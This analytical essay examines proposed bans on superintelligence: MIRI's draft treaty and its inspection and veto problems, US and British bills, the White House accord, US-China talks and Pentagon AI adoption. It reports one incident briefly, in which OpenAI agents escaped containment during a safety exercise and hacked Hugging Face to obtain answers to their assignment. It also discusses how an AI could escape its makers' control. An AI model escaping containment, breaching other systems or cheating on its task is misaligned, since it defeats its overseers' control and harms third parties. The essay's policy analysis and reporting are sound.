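Scher would also consider paying informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests that national leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to join a covert project even when a superior orders it, which bears directly on armies. But informants can be slow to come forward. Biopreparat had been running for about fifteen years when Pasechnik defected.

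### How likely inspectors are to find a secret project

How easily a data centre can be detected depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who use public sources.

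Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They do not estimate the probability. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. The two expect further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper bound on how many a secret project could have.

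MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Even the lower figure is troubling, because 10,000 chips in one place would pass the treaty's ceiling in three days and reach 10^25 FLOP, the range of GPT-4, in about a month. MIRI argues that hidden chips would wear out, that their owners would also need researchers, and that the number left would probably be too low to be a major concern, though it admits this is hard to predict.

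*AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, describes a different plan, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win under this plan at less than 10 per cent. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the modelling behind this estimate a best guess, on which team members had different intuitions. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, well inside MIRI's range.

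The 10 per cent figure does not apply to MIRI's treaty, under which a cheat's chance of success could be considerably higher. In *AI 2040*, monitored AI projects continue, so a cheat with roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents has to outpace rivals in a world that has about 200 million. Under MIRI's draft the rivals have stopped, and the cheat only needs to avoid detection for long enough.

The record of nuclear inspection is somewhat encouraging. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest systems for checking nuclear treaties have had no known major failures and have caught the few known attempts at serious violations, while weaker earlier systems missed some. That record would not include a violation that nobody discovered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regime is only about as good as its weakest part,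 because a state that wants to cheat will break the rule that inspectors are worst at checking. In MIRI's draft, the hardest rule to check is probably the ban on research.

### Secrets, suspicion and the two powers in charge

Governments may refuse inspectors to protect military secrets. The draft treaty addresses this with the lighter checks in Article VII, a ban on removing data from training sites, and a promise to develop inspection methods that reveal less. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, sketches equipment that rival states could fit to existing data centres to check how they are used without exposing what is on them. The equipment is still a design, and Cankaya invites corrections from engineers. Cankaya also argues that checks must withstand deliberate evasion, especially if military systems have no exemption.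 The lighter checks are hard to reconcile with this, because they would give foreign inspectors the least access to the buildings most likely to house a secret military programme.

The drafters expect that the "PRC will assume the U.S. is hiding chips", and that the U.S. will assume the same of China. They therefore reject a voluntary register and want each power to investigate the other with its own agencies. Some doubt would remain, and governments would have to decide how much they could accept. War on the Rocks compares this to the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when Washington and Moscow could not agree on a yearly number of on-site inspections. Each side's number was a political judgement about acceptable doubt, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

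The weakest point of the inspection system is the body that orders challenge inspections, the Executive Council. It initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either country can block a challenge inspection of its own territory or a formal finding that it has broken the treaty. The draft takes its inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but drops the convention's rule that the accused country has no vote.

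They argue that the arrangement reflects where power lies, and add that the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States would still have its own intelligence, and the veto would look suspicious. Article XII would then let it act on credible evidence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. The council would review such attacks only afterwards. Between these two countries, the treaty therefore relies on much the same threat that Yudkowsky's critics thought could start a nuclear war.

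Other members' armies would need American and Chinese approval for medium-sized training runs, but those members would have no vote on the council. They could only recommend amendments, while the United States and China, as the two council members, could adopt one by themselves. The ban as drafted exempts no state, but the amendment procedure would let the two countries agree later to exempt themselves.

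### An earlier treaty and the question of a joint laboratory

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a shorter Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. It would require each state to prohibit the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of AI systems above a threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. This draft is much stricter than MIRI's about existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold, which an army could keep running under MIRI's treaty but would have to give up under this one. Its compliance checks are much weaker, because states would report their own hardware and leave the creation of an inspection agency to later negotiations. A state could also withdraw on six months' notice. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice and makes a departing state give up or disable its large clusters first.

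No clause lets the planned agency train a model above the threshold, even though the agency would study very powerful AI to learn how to control it. A joint international laboratory would have to be in some country, and if that country had joined the treaty, it would have to prohibit the work. On the plainest reading, the treaty therefore has no exemption for such a laboratory, though the agency could raise or lift the threshold for everyone if it had compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built safely. The omission looks deliberate, because Miotti and Wasil both knew of proposals for a joint project that would do work illegal everywhere else. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes such a project, and Miotti co-wrote a proposal for one in 2023.

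For now, MIRI's drafters reject a joint international project to build superintelligence, because they think nobody, including an international body, knows how to make it safe. They list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending the halt. MIRI has not ruled out one use for a joint laboratory before the halt ends. After a decade without frontier research, governments would have little idea what a covert project might have achieved. An international team could try to find out, working under close supervision with only as many chips as a cheat might have. The MIRI researcher who discusses this idea is torn, sometimes seeing it as ordinary security testing and sometimes as proposing that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff".

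## What governments have accepted so far, and whether they would bind themselves

No government has accepted a ban like the one MIRI drafted. The AI laws and agreements that governments have accepted mostly regulate companies, and the two main European ones explicitly exempt the military.

### The European exclusions

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules have applied in stages since February 2025. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exemption depends on a system's purpose, so a weapons company can use it as well as a defence ministry. It still works much like an exemption for particular actors, because hardly anyone except armies, intelligence agencies and their suppliers has such a purpose. If an army passes a system on to the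 civilian police, the Act applies to it.

If the exclusion were deleted, armies could still train models of any size, because the Act has no compute ceiling. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test the model, reduce its dangers and report serious incidents.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States and Britain were among the first to sign. Unlike most AI rules, the convention applies primarily to public authorities. But Article 3 excludes national defence and lets each country decide whether to cover national security work, provided that the work respects international law and democratic institutions.

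Both exclusions partly reflect legal limits on the organisations that wrote them. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its remit. The exclusions are therefore poor evidence of what the same governments would accept in an arms-control treaty.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the incident when they announced their bill on 3 September.

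The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It defines superintelligence broadly. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

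The summary states that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy such a system. The bill forbids any person to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one "precursor" trait, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). Neither phrase settles whether the ban covers federal agencies and the armed forces. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, as the Supreme Court did in a 2019 patent case against the Postal Service. Unless the bill defines "person" more broadly, the Pentagon would have a good argument that the ban does not apply to it.

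The penalties also seem designed for the private sector. A military officer could in principle be imprisoned for up to 20 years, but the Air Force would face no equivalent of the "corporate death penalty" for entities. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That is an awkward precedent for a ban without exemptions, because American law forbids private citizens to make nuclear weapons but authorises the Department of Energy to make them for the military.

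If the bill did bind the Pentagon, it would go much further than MIRI's draft treaty, which lets armies keep the models they have. The bill bans possession of models with precursor traits, which include the capacity to automate AI research, to deceive humans and to help design weapons of mass destruction. *Reason* points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research and hack into computers. The Pentagon would therefore have to give up models it already uses.

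*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives the bill "long odds" of passing a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, which would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Casar thought this version might attract some Republicans.

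An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, shows how fear of superintelligence can lead towards state control instead. Under its text on congress.wiki, officials would propose options to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". A government that nationalised the leading laboratories to manage superintelligence would become its developer.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence. A British statute binds the Crown, including government departments and the armed forces, only through express wording or necessary implication. If the bill has no such wording, the ban would apply to private companies but probably not to the Ministry of Defence.

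### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", so the accord's name does not refer to AI beyond human ability. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside checks and supervision by independent boards. Trump called the pact "morally binding".

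The accord puts no limit on training and gives duties only to the companies that signed it. Some of those companies supply the Pentagon's most capable models, so their safety checks may indirectly cover models that soldiers later use. But the accord does not restrict models that the government trains for itself. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) adds that the accord does not cover autonomous weapons or legally compel the companies to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

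### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days before the companies signed. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A hotline could help after a military model did something dangerous, but neither side has to refrain from building such a model.

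In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. The agreement extends an understanding from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The new understanding covers how armies use AI but not how it is trained, which Yudkowsky's ban would restrict for everyone. An army could train the largest model in history and keep the promise, as long as an officer took part in decisions to fire. If the danger is a superintelligence escaping its makers' control, that could happen during training or testing, before any officer had a decision to make. The promise is also hard to check, because a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its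 target.

### What the US military is doing

Meanwhile the United States is putting frontier models into its armed forces as quickly as it can. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks. On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the memorandum, sets out its main instructions:

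- Agencies have 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers.
- The Pentagon has 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and part of the new policy will be classified.
- AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".
- Contracts must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

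The contract rule followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "any lawful use" because it wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal court then blocked the designation. MIRI's treaty would in effect let Chinese inspectors switch off the US government's AI. The government seems unlikely to accept that when it will not give an American supplier the same power.

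Some Democrats, as well as Republicans, support military AI. The *AI Guardrails Act*, which Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would limit some military uses of AI, but it begins by urging the Pentagon to develop and field AI "at speed and at scale". Biden's 2024 memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced, also promoted adoption, though with more emphasis on testing by civilian agencies.

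The Pentagon buys its frontier models from companies that train them for the commercial market. A ban on company training runs would cut off its supply of new models unless lawmakers let companies train for the military or the Pentagon built its own laboratory. If Congress banned only companies from training models, the military would therefore have a strong motive to start the kind of state programme that Yudkowsky wanted to rule out.

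### Would a country give up its lead?

Mahmood argues that the United States will not give up its advantage in AI because no leading power has ever given up an advantage by treaty. The major nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, such as SALT II and New START, set equal limits for countries that were already roughly equal. A side that was behind signed only if it had concluded it could not win the competition. Some American policymakers want to extend the US lead over China by up to two years before negotiating, so that China will accept worse terms. Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", using "superintelligence" in its new official sense of AI in general.

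The nuclear talks of 1946 support the objection. The United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but it would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

Leaders have sometimes accepted limits on their own weapons. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped battleships it was still building, although it could have outbuilt everyone else, and Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths as large as America's. The arrangement lasted until 1934, when Japan, which had come to resent the unequal terms, gave notice that it would leave. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return, though the United States still had better weapons.

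Washington and Beijing are also closer to equal in AI than Washington and Moscow were in nuclear weapons in 1946. By the estimates Mahmood cites, American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months. The gap in chips is much wider, since China makes about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States. Under MIRI's draft, both countries would keep their legal chips and existing models, so the United States would keep much of its economic advantage but give up the chance to make it decisive.

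### If the other side cheats

The usual objection to acting alone is that a country that stops while its rival continues in secret could lose everything. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill as a "permanent, unilateral ban", though he thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. The bill directs the government to seek agreements with other countries, but its summary does not make the American ban conditional on them. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, reject a mandatory pause without an international agreement. This objection applies less to Yudkowsky's proposal, because he wanted a multinational agreement from the start.

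Mahmood calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing development, whether or not the other stops. Whether that is right depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. Suppose a government values the present situation at 1, extinction at 0 and sole control of an obedient superintelligence at *W*. It believes that building superintelligence would kill everyone with probability *p*. If its rival has really stopped, the government should stop too whenever (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than 1. If *p* is 95 per cent, building makes sense only if *W* is above 20. If *p* is 10 per cent, *W* only has to exceed 1.11, and many leaders would probably put it higher.

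If a rival is building advanced AI anyway, stopping does not remove the danger, and most governments would prefer to race unless racing made the danger much worse. Two governments that both thought the risk was very high would therefore each want to stop, provided they could be confident the other had too. Inspections could provide some of that confidence, although they might miss smaller secret projects. If both governments put the risk at 10 per cent, inspections would have to be backed by penalties large enough to deter cheating.

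### Whether a lasting ban needs a world government

Some critics accept that governments might agree to a pause but doubt that they could sustain it for decades. They compare the task to the long effort to close tax havens. Most governments want to end them, but any country that offers low taxes attracts money from the rest. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined. The critics argue that only a world government with extensive surveillance powers could prevent that, and that its effects on political life could outlast the ban.

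Their best evidence is the falling cost of training. In 2023, a training run of 10^24 FLOP cost roughly $1 million. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and by one estimate, better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. If both trends continued for ten years, achieving the same result as the 2023 run would cost about $6. A ban would slow both trends by restricting chips and research. If chips got no cheaper and algorithms improved at the reduced rate that MIRI guesses, the cost after ten years would be about $26,000, which a great many people could afford.

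How much this matters depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs. Models trained with 10^24 FLOP today are far from superintelligent. But Joseph Carlsmith, who researched the brain's computing power, gave a middle estimate of about 10^15 FLOP a second. At that rate, a brain would perform roughly 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds. If engineers ever learned to train machines that efficiently, a human-level AI would fit under MIRI's ceiling.

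The critics are probably right that a ban lasting many decades would need a world government, but the case for one is much weaker if the ban is shorter. The IAEA and the OPCW inspect sites around the world without governing it, and as long as dangerous training needs large clusters, inspectors can concentrate on data centres and chip factories and leave private homes alone. MIRI wants to use the time to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Ordinary treaties may be enough if that takes ten years, but if it takes fifty, governments would need either far more intrusive policing or a way to control AI that nobody has yet proposed.

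### Deterrence or a slower pace

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain states without a signed agreement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and at the extreme they could bomb its data centres. The three argue that the great powers are already in this position because large AI projects are easy to sabotage.

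Deterrence of this kind makes no exception for militaries, since a state laboratory would be the most obvious target. But it would let every state continue advanced AI work until a rival felt threatened. Governments would have to guess when that would happen, and a wrong guess could start the war that critics of Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes feared. Deterrence also offers no protection if the dangerous threshold comes earlier than anyone expects, or if several states approach it together and none of them strikes.

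Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) opposes a general pause and proposes legislation for frontier laboratories. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a laboratory uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. The proposal is far more likely to become law than Yudkowsky's ban, but it puts the government in charge of overseeing companies, and the government's own projects would need a separate check.

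### Who in power believes in the danger

Supporters of a ban without exemptions answer most of these objections with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a leader who expected to be killed by superintelligence would have no reason to cheat.

Some people in Washington seem to take the danger seriously. Sanders describes AI as an existential threat to humanity, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections. President Trump does not appear to share their view. At the UN he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

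The head of China's spy service has warned that AI seriously threatens the Communist Party's rule, according to Mahmood. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is notable because it appeared in such an official outlet, but it does not commit the army to anything.

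Whether a leader would accept limits on their own government also depends on what they fear. Sanders blames "Big Tech oligarchs" for losing control of their machines, and China's spy chief worries about political stability. People with either concern might feel safer if the state took over the technology. Only a leader who expected a government laboratory to lose control of its AI too would have reason to close it.
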